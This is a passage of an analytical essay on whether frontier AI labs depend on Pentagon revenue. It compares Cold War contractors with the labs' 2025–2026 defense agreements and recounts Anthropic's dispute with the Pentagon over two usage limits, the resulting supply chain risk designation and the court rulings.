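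Four years later the government needed a plant for the hydrogen bomb. DuPont's president, Crawford Greenewalt, said the company had not wanted the job, according to TIME's *How to Make a Buck*. It agreed only after assurances "from highest governmental sources" that the project was vital, and again asked for a fee of one dollar. Johnston, a historian of the nuclear industry, dates DuPont's work at the new site, Savannah River in South Carolina, from 1950 to 1989, almost forty years compared with four on its earlier project.

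Dow Chemical had an equally small financial interest in napalm, its best-known military product, and chose to keep making it despite heavy pressure to stop. In 1965, Dow won a contract to make a new kind of napalm, a burning jelly that the Air Force dropped in Vietnam. Dow said publicly that the contract had brought in about $5 million in one year, less than 0.5% of its sales, and would bring in about half that share the next year. Protesters picketed its meetings and organized a national boycott of its other products, according to TIME's *Corporations*. EBSCO's entry on the company says that other napalm manufacturers gave in to the protests and stopped.

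Dow's board met opponents of the war in May 1968 and then voted to renew its napalm contract, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)*. Dow stopped making napalm only in 1969, after it lost the bidding for a new contract. It stopped so quietly that months later students at Notre Dame locked up one of its recruiters to protest production that had already ended.

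A boycott threatened the 99.5 percent of Dow's sales that had nothing to do with napalm, so Dow had good financial reason to stop making it. Dependence on the Pentagon's payments is therefore a poor explanation for its decision to continue. The manufacturers that quit had also been free to do so, and they differed from Dow in what their managers thought was right or how much public criticism they could bear. Leaving defense work is easier for a company that gets little of its revenue from it, but managers still have to want to leave, and among these companies several did not, or not for long.

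### The Cold War firm most like a frontier lab

Of these companies, AT&T is the closest match to a frontier lab. Its 4 percent falls between the rough shares Dubach gives for Anthropic and OpenAI. Like a frontier lab, it had scarce skills the military could not easily buy elsewhere, and it employed scientists whose opinions the White House had to consider. (Employee protest later pushed Google out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage.) AT&T's record suggests that such a company can resist a threat to cancel a contract but may still do what the government asks for decades.

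AT&T differed most from today's frontier labs in how secure its customer base was. Its telephone customers had nowhere else to go, so it could lend managers to Sandia for free and wait out years of criticism. Frontier labs compete for customers who can switch to another model, and in that respect they are as exposed to a boycott as Dow was. Several of them also spend more than they earn, which may make even a modest contract more welcome to them than it was to AT&T. But no frontier lab has the weakness that worried Wilson in 1949, which was a legal monopoly that the government was asking a court to break up.

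AT&T could also keep its military work separate from its ordinary business. Nike missiles were a different product from its telephone service, and Sandia was a separate corporation on a military base. A frontier lab sells the Pentagon much the same model that it sells to everyone else, so a dispute about military use can quickly become a dispute about its main product. The military would still be interested in that product if the lab left a contract.

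The labs also differ in their corporate backing. Google DeepMind is the most like Bell Labs, because its parent has a very large income from other business. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent. xAI's arrangement is nearly the reverse of AT&T's, since its parent, SpaceX, launches satellites and spacecraft for the Pentagon and NASA. The government could have more influence over xAI through SpaceX's launch contracts than through its purchases of xAI's models.

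## How large are defense contracts beside the labs' revenue and investment?

In June and July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. That figure is the contract ceiling, the most the department may spend under each agreement. At signing, it obligated, or legally committed to pay, only about $2 million to each lab. The obligated amount is the better guide to what the agreements were worth to the labs at the start, because a lab can't come to depend on money the department has only said it might spend.

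### What the Pentagon ordered in 2025

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement, the first of the four, at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998 obligated. The notices for Google, reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), and for Anthropic, in HigherGov's database entry *HQ08832590014*, give the same two figures. HigherGov also lists $2.0 million for the next agreement in the series, presumably xAI's. The obligated amounts total about $8 million for the four labs. The labs would share $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option, which Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* warned was not guaranteed.

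The amount obligated to OpenAI then barely changed. By the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. US Cyber Command committed more money to OpenAI, $3.5 million, in a much less publicized one-year agreement for "AI platform training" in October 2025, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*.

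These figures may be too low. The awards are "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of contract that avoids most federal purchasing rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had or what they were worth. Classified orders might not appear in public. The whole ceiling, a deliberately generous figure, is therefore a safer test of the contractor argument. Anthropic describes its award as a two-year agreement, so the ceiling comes to $100 million a year for each lab.

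The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which made the awards, said it wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as produce text (CDAO, 2025). Fuller terms became public after The Intercept, a news site, sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the labs agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decisions.

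All four labs also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give a lab test data and brief it on military missions, threats and plans for AI. In return, the lab would brief officials on how its models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast risks from coming models, and take part in simulated scenarios. Google was also to report on foreign adversaries' AI techniques. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. The terms also let the labs influence what the Pentagon thinks it needs, and revenue figures don't measure that influence.

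The Pentagon lacks some of the controls over the labs that it had over its Cold War contractors. Officials examined Lockheed's books because the government paid according to cost. The labs' agreements pay a fixed amount, and HigherGov lists OpenAI's as exempt from the federal cost accounting standards. Other transaction agreements also let the two sides negotiate who owns inventions and data.

The Pentagon adopted this kind of contract for technology companies because it had little bargaining power with them. It is the only buyer of missiles and aircraft carriers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but in Silicon Valley it was "not even an important minority buyer", said Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist who helped bring these contracts there. She said the Pentagon had to change how it did business if it wanted companies there to sell to it. In the 1960s, by contrast,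 the government set its terms unilaterally and the aircraft makers accepted them.

### One-dollar deals and classified networks

Civilian agencies paid the labs almost nothing. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1, according to the General Services Administration (GSA 2025), which buys for federal agencies. The next month xAI offered its Grok models at $0.42 per agency, which GSA (2025) called the lowest price in the program, and agreed to provide engineers to help agencies install them. OpenAI, Google and Meta joined the same program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*.

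DuPont also asked for a fee of one dollar when it built plutonium plants, but the government paid its costs. A lab that sells its model for $1 presumably pays most of the cost of running it. The lab may hope that officials will get used to the product and later pay full price, or it may want goodwill. These deals brought the labs more government users but almost no revenue.

In 2026 the Pentagon moved from AI prototypes to using AI on its classified networks. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an agreement late on February 27. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with more companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that these cover systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which can store classified information. PrivacySavvy's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and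 OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* names seven suppliers: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Anthropic was absent because it had refused to drop two limits on military use. Signing seven companies made the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them and left each with a smaller share of the work.

The prices of these agreements are not public. OpenAI's February deal amended its 2025 agreement, but HigherGov's entry, updated a month later, still shows only $2.0 million obligated. Either the move to classified networks brought OpenAI little new money at first, or the public record leaves that money out. The amendment did bring OpenAI closer to military operations by providing for its engineers to work alongside government staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run those operations.

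A disputed clause in the amended agreement bears on how much the Pentagon can get from a lab it pays so little. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a version of the contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI says that this version was the Pentagon's draft and that the department agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

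If OpenAI's account is right, it rejected a term it disliked and kept the contract, as one would expect of a supplier with little at stake. If the signed version included the clause, OpenAI made a concession about how its main product behaves when the known payments were a few million dollars. Fear of losing that money would be a poor explanation for the concession.

### The contracts as a share of revenue

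Comparisons of defense contracts with the labs' revenue often mix two measures of revenue. Earned revenue is what a company took in over a stated period. Run-rate revenue is the revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year, so a fast-growing company's run rate is well above what it has earned in any actual year.

Anthropic's earned revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Annualized, those figures are $5.6 billion and $68 billion. If Anthropic received $100 million a year from its Pentagon agreement, that would be 1.8 percent of the first annualized figure and 0.15 percent of the second. The drop in share would be due entirely to growth in sales to other customers.

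OpenAI's public revenue figures are mostly run rates. It reported $10 billion in June 2025, when it signed with the Pentagon. By September 2026 the figure was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). News outlets had earlier reported $70 billion because OpenAI had recalculated its sales for investors using Anthropic's accounting. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and treats the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. The real gap in size between the companies is therefore smaller than the gap between Anthropic's $68 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion.

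| Lab | Period | Annual revenue | How measured | $100 million as a share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Third quarter 2025 | $5.6 billion | Earned in the quarter, times four | 1.8% | Nolan |
| Anthropic | Third quarter 2026 | $68 billion | Same | 0.15% | Nolan |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | $10 billion | Run rate | 1.0% | Breaking Defense |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | Earned in the year | 0.8% | Dubach |
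| OpenAI | September 2026 | About $50 billion | Run rate | 0.2% | Mills |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | About $70 billion | Run rate, Anthropic's accounting | 0.14% | Mills |

Multiplying a quarter by four also overstates Anthropic's annual revenue. The company took in $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If its fourth quarter only matched its third, the year's revenue would be about $50 billion, and the Pentagon's $100 million would equal 0.2 percent of it. No reasonable choice of measure changes this comparison much. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic needed a little over a day to take in $200 million, the contract ceiling, and about sixteen minutes to take in the $2 million that the Pentagon had actually committed.

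A single agreement doesn't cover all of a lab's government business, and Anthropic's executives gave the court more direct figures when the company sued the Pentagon in 2026. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said that more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue was tied to the Defense Department, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Recurring revenue is close to a run rate, and domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse* describes the sum as expected, so Anthropic may not have collected much of it. Since the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under the 2025 agreement, most of the $150 million must have been due from other contracts or from options that the Pentagon had not yet exercised.

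Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion in February 2026, according to Dubach, so defense came to roughly 1 percent of it. Recurring revenue from government customers quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, domain-b reports, and Anthropic had expected public sector revenue to approach $500 million for the year. That would still be only about 1 percent of the roughly $50 billion the company was on course to earn in 2026. The government figures are unlikely to be too low, because Anthropic was asking a court for relief and had a strong reason to make its government business sound valuable.

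They can also be used to check the shares that Dubach published without a source. The 2 percent for Anthropic works out to $280 million of its February revenue, which is believable if civilian and intelligence agencies also bought something. The 5 percent for OpenAI looks too high. It would mean about $655 million of the company's 2025 revenue, more than three times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Only about $5.5 million had been obligated under its agreements with the Pentagon and Cyber Command. Sales through partners could explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it.

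Totals for "AI companies" can greatly overstate the labs' defense contracts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts more than $5.8 billion that the Defense Department earmarked in one fiscal year for nine AI firms. That total covers all of the firms' defense work, and some of the nine merely own a large stake in an award winner. The roughly $8 million obligated to the four labs under the 2025 agreements would be about 0.14 percent of the total.

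### Money from investors

Even a company with few sales can do without a customer if investors will cover its costs. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The remaining cash is about 650 times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. If Anthropic earned 4 percent on it, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would receive $5.2 billion a year in interest, about 26 times the agreement's ceiling.

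Investors have been far more willing to fund the labs than they were to fund Cold War contractors, which had debts and low-rated bonds. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, three months before its Pentagon award. Anthropic's Series H funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*.

Comparing the contracts with revenue or cash may still make them look too small, because a struggling company worries about its losses. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing. A contract that paid $100 million a year would bring in $25 million a quarter, equal to 4 percent of that loss before the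 costs of doing the work. That share is larger than 0.15 percent, but Anthropic would still need other customers and investors to cover almost all of the loss.

Investors can change their minds, and Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing in the coming years than it has in cash. Its executives also told the court that the dispute with the Pentagon could shake investors' confidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely give such warnings, government contractors especially. But Anthropic fears here that the government will frighten off people who would otherwise pay. This is the power to block, and the government would have it even if it had never bought anything from Anthropic.

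### xAI, Google and Palantir

For two of the four labs, the comparison depends on the parent company. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so $100 million a year would be around 0.03 percent of its sales. The managers who run Google's public sector business have reason to care about the Pentagon's next order, as Bell Labs' missile engineers did, but Alphabet could lose the whole agreement without its shareholders noticing.

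xAI is harder to place because it belongs to SpaceX. Its Pentagon agreement is as small as the others. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in June 2026, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It has large private customers as well. One of them is Anthropic, which reportedly rents computing power from xAI for $1.25 billion a month (Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* traces the figure to SpaceX's own filing). A single month of that rent is more than the combined ceilings of all four labs' 2025 agreements.

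If xAI refused a military request, officials could still put pressure on it through SpaceX's launch contracts. They would have to be careful, since the government relies on SpaceX's rockets and could not quickly replace them. The Cold War Pentagon and its aircraft makers had a similar relationship, in which each side had a lot to lose. Because of its rockets, SpaceX is the only parent of a frontier lab to which the Cold War comparison applies at all well.

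Among prominent AI companies, Palantir most resembles a defense contractor, though it is not a frontier lab, since its software often uses other companies' models. Government customers supplied about $2.4 billion of its $4.48 billion in revenue in 2025. Dubach writes that its contract for the Maven Smart System, which military staff use to follow a battlefield and identify targets, grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. In July 2025 the Army combined 75 of its software contracts into one agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits a surge in military work with making the company profitable in 2022.

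Despite depending that heavily on the government, Palantir sued it in 2016 for shutting the company out of an Army contract, and later won the work. The case shows that a company can take its biggest customer to court and keep the business, but not that Palantir could refuse a Pentagon order, since it was suing to be allowed to sell more.

Palantir started by selling to intelligence agencies and the military and found commercial customers later. OpenAI and Anthropic had built large commercial businesses before the Pentagon gave them much work. Their defense sales would have to grow far faster than their other sales to reach the share of revenue they make up at Palantir.

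### Could defense spending catch up?

People who expect the labs to become contractors can reply that the 2025 agreements were only a beginning. The Pentagon budgeted $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 and requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. Since 2016, Congress has also allowed it to move a successful prototype directly into production, where payments are large and steady, without holding another competition.

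If the Pentagon's whole $13.4 billion went to OpenAI and Anthropic, it would equal about a ninth of their combined annualized revenue, which was about $118 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Counting OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own lowers the fraction to about a tenth. The equivalent share at General Electric in 1962 was about twice as large, and it did not make the company dependent on the Pentagon.

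The labs would receive much less than this. The request covers autonomous systems as well as AI, so much of the money will go to drones and other vehicles, and companies such as Palantir and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, will compete for the rest. Dubach also concedes that the request might not be approved unchanged.

One can also turn the question around and ask what the Pentagon would have to spend. If the two labs' other sales stayed at $118 billion, defense payments would have to reach these levels to match the shares of 1962:

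| Share to match | Annual payments to OpenAI and Anthropic together |
|---|---|
| AT&T, 4% | $4.9 billion |
| General Electric, 21% | $31 billion |
| Boeing, 65% | $219 billion |

Matching AT&T's share is feasible, since it would take a little over a third of the AI request. Matching General Electric's would take more than twice the request, and matching Boeing's would take about a quarter of the $892.6 billion the administration sought for all of defense.

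The comparison also changes quickly as the labs' revenue grows. In February 2026 the $13.4 billion request was nearly as large as Anthropic's annualized revenue, and Dubach pointed out that the Pentagon's AI budget category was bigger than most of the companies selling AI. By the third quarter the same request was about a fifth of Anthropic's annualized revenue. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) reports an even steeper rise than the Pentagon's, with the value of federal AI contracts growing from $355 million in 2022 to $4.6 billion in 2023. But a contract's value can be a hundred times what the government has committed to pay, as it was for the labs in 2025.

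The contractor argument is more likely to hold if the labs' other sales collapse. Competitors could undercut them, or customers could decide that the models are not worth the price. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost three-quarters of their revenue and won a third of the $13.4 billion, defense would supply about 13 percent of their income. That is still below General Electric's share, but companies that had just lost most of their customers would have a strong reason to keep one that was still paying. A slump would therefore increase the Pentagon's power over the labs by more than one would expect from the percentage alone. Similarly, debt made General Dynamics more desperate than Boeing in 1962, even though their government shares were the same.

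### Why a lab might want the money anyway

Dubach's argument requires only that labs losing money find steady income attractive, so it can hold even if the contracts are small. Dubach estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion more than it took in during 2025 and that Anthropic was losing $3 billion to $5 billion a year. According to the essay, neither had a clear path to profit before 2027.

*Defense Dividends*, in Phenomenal World, also argues that technology companies turn to the Pentagon as a "vital hedge" against strong competition, slow economic growth and doubts about whether AI can make money. The hedge includes subsidies, patronage and diplomatic help with expansion abroad as well as contracts. The article's evidence for weak demand is a 2025 MIT study in which 95 percent of organizations had seen no return on their generative AI spending.

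The premise about losses is now weaker. Anthropic reported an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, well before Dubach thought it possible, and by Mowshowitz's reading the company brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. The MIT study was about what buyers gained, but they kept buying regardless, and Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same period a year earlier. A company that swings between profit and loss might still welcome a reliable customer, but it needs one less than a company with no end to its losses in sight.

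So far the Pentagon has not been a very reliable customer. Dubach notes that more than half of its contract dollars go through "indefinite quantity" contracts, which typically run for five years with options to extend. The buyer decides later how much to order, so a long contract does not guarantee steady income. The labs' agreements ran for two years with 1 percent of the money committed, and Anthropic's government business, which had quadrupled in a month, was in danger weeks later because of a dispute over terms. Republic Aviation's swings in the 1950s are a closer parallel than the dependable income that Dubach describes.

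The labs do want government work, and they have spent money to get it. OpenAI set up a government division on the day of its Pentagon award (OpenAI 2025), and xAI announced its own in July. OpenAI also put Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, on its board. The labs may want the briefings and test data that the agreements promise, or a reputation for reliability that helps them sell to banks and hospitals. Dubach describes Palantir's strategy in similar terms, saying that the government pays for the technology and proves that it works, while commercial customers justify the share price.

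None of these benefits requires a large contract, and a lab could lose most of them if it fell out with the Pentagon. But a customer has less power over a lab that wants its approval than over one that needs its money to meet payroll. The need for Pentagon money is greatest in the divisions that sell to it. OpenAI has advertised for defense sales directors with a Top Secret clearance and a target of more than $2 million a year each. A canceled Pentagon contract could wipe out a year of a director's work, so the directors will argue for keeping the Pentagon happy, including with colleagues who bring in the company's other $50 billion.

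## What happened when a lab with little defense income refused the Pentagon?

In June 2018, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after several thousand employees signed a letter against the work. The contract was tiny compared with the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, so leaving cost almost nothing. The Pentagon turned to other companies but did not blacklist Google, which later sold it cloud computing. After the protest, Google also pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in 2025, and by May 2026 it had agreed to supply models for classified networks.

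Google's exit from Maven fits the view that a company with little defense income can refuse the Pentagon, but it was an easy case because the Pentagon did so little to resist. Anthropic's 2026 dispute is a harder test. Defense brought in only about 1 percent of the company's revenue, as at Google, but this time the Pentagon badly wanted a concession and threatened the company with much more than the loss of a contract.

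### "Any lawful use" and two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of their dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. The Pentagon's terms of use were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

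In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four labs to accept it, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

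Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued his case in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would not prevent them. Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it.

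Officials were already nervous after a raid in January, in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the operation used Claude. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Michael took it as a sign that the company might object to such operations. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) summarizes a podcast interview in which Michael recalled worrying that the software might refuse a request during the next raid and leave troops in danger. He said that when he told Hegseth, the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier with no alternative. By this account, the confrontation grew out of the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic.

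### The deadline and the rival deal

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. This contradicted the first threat, because it treated Claude as essential rather than too dangerous to use.

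The contract, worth at most $100 million a year, was a small part of what Hegseth threatened to take away. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one. If Hegseth had threatened only to end the contract, he would have been threatening something Amodei had already offered to help with.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He warned that he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" against the company if it did not help during the phase-out. Shortly afterward, Hegseth announced the designation, which the government normally applies to firms associated with adversaries such as China and Russia (Fortune,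 2026).

Agencies obeyed within about a week, before the government had given Anthropic a formal chance to respond. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, sent the company stop-work orders.

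OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks late on the night of the deadline. It seemingly accepted the Pentagon's terms without the contractual limits Anthropic had wanted, but said other safeguards would have the same effect, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*. After heavy criticism, OpenAI admitted the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said it was renegotiating some terms. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned, saying that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI kept the Pentagon as a customer but lost a senior engineer and some of its reputation. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory predicts this kind of conflict when outsiders want incompatible things.

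The other labs also signed. In May, Michael said that agreements with eight leading AI developers let the Pentagon use their tools "for all lawful use cases", according to Defense One (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI had 2025 agreements with the same ceiling as Anthropic's and, counting their parent companies, at least as much other income. If getting only a small share of revenue from defense were enough to make a lab refuse, all four would have refused. That small share made refusing affordable, but Anthropic also had to want to refuse. Anthropic said that dropping the two limits would have contradicted its founding purpose.

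### How far the designation reached

When the Pentagon ends a contract, the supplier loses the Pentagon's payments, but a designation also affects what other companies buy. Hegseth issued two designations under separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. One law, Section 3252, applies to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of troops. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly.

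Under Section 3252, Anthropic could not supply its products for such systems as either a contractor or a subcontractor. A company building intelligence software for the Army with Claude in it had to take Claude out, even if Anthropic had never dealt with the Army. The Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to write the ban into all current and future defense contracts. Contractors had to certify they were not using Claude in their Pentagon work.

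But Section 3252 doesn't restrict a contractor's other business. It doesn't cover equipment a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract, and it gives the secretary no power over sales to other agencies. An aircraft maker could remove Claude from a missile program and still use it to design airliners.

Hegseth's announcement on February 27 went much further. He wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have made Google, Amazon and Microsoft choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It would also have stopped SpaceX from renting computing power to Anthropic, as SpaceX now does. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized such an order and asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it literally.

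But he had not withdrawn the order, and the lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it. Several law firms told clients that defense contractors might want to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. Judge Lin pointed out that, even without legal authority, the Pentagon could enforce the order by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

That possibility complicates the argument from revenue shares. A firm like Lockheed Martin, which makes nearly three-quarters of its sales to the US government, has a strong reason to drop a software supplier rather than risk offending the Pentagon. Officials can therefore use traditional contractors' dependence to put pressure on a lab that doesn't rely on defense income itself. How much this hurts the lab depends on how many of its private customers also sell to the military, which its government revenue share does not measure.

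### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic said in its complaint that "hundreds of millions of dollars" were at near-term risk because agencies were canceling contracts and private deals were in doubt, Nolan reports. Its executives estimated in sworn declarations that, if all the orders took full effect, revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

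The larger estimate depends on the loss of customers other than the Pentagon. The company had reported a little over $150 million in annual recurring revenue tied to the Defense Department, so losing all of it would not have cost billions. Most of the remaining loss would have had to come from companies that bought Claude for their own use and feared trouble with the government.

One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the orders, and investors raised similar worries. Trade associations for government contractors told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared the same could happen to them. Anthropic had an incentive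 to overstate its losses, but Judge Lin called its evidence "unrebutted".

Anthropic's revenue then rose from an annualized $14 billion or so in February to $68 billion in the third quarter. The government's lawyers argued that the company's rising valuation weakened its claim of harm. Judge Lin answered that she had suspended the orders in her case on March 26, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Most of the company's growth had therefore come while those orders were suspended, and its success could not show what would have happened if they had stayed in effect.

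Growth this fast could also hide a large loss. If the dispute cost Anthropic a hypothetical $3 billion in 2026, that would be about 6 percent of the roughly $50 billion it was on course to earn. OpenAI's revenue also rose steeply, so general demand for AI probably drove much of Anthropic's growth. Anthropic may also have gained customers who admired its refusal, and their purchases would conceal the departure of others.

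By late September, the company said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The March declarations cannot confirm this because they were forecasts. In its October prospectus, the company warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

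The growth does suggest, more narrowly, that a lab can prosper while the Pentagon is trying to get rid of its product. Judge Lin's injunction did not cover the designation under the 2018 law, and on April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend it. The court described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic multiplied its revenue while that designation stayed in force. It is unknown whether a lab could prosper if every military contractor had to stop dealing with it, because Hegseth's wider order was in effect for only a few weeks.

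### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued on March 9, ten days after the orders. This fits the idea that a company with little government revenue at risk can afford to sue. Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because only the D.C. Circuit may review designations under the 2018 law.

On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. Judge Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The same usage limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a security clearance. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

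She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting without first giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. She held that the designation broke Section 3252 too, because that law concerns an adversary who might sabotage or secretly subvert a system, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also required Hegseth to explain what milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so. The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to provide the risk assessment, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating the contract.

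Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means, so although a lab can fight punishment for refusing in court, it cannot force the Pentagon to remain a customer.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25 in case No. 26-1049. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

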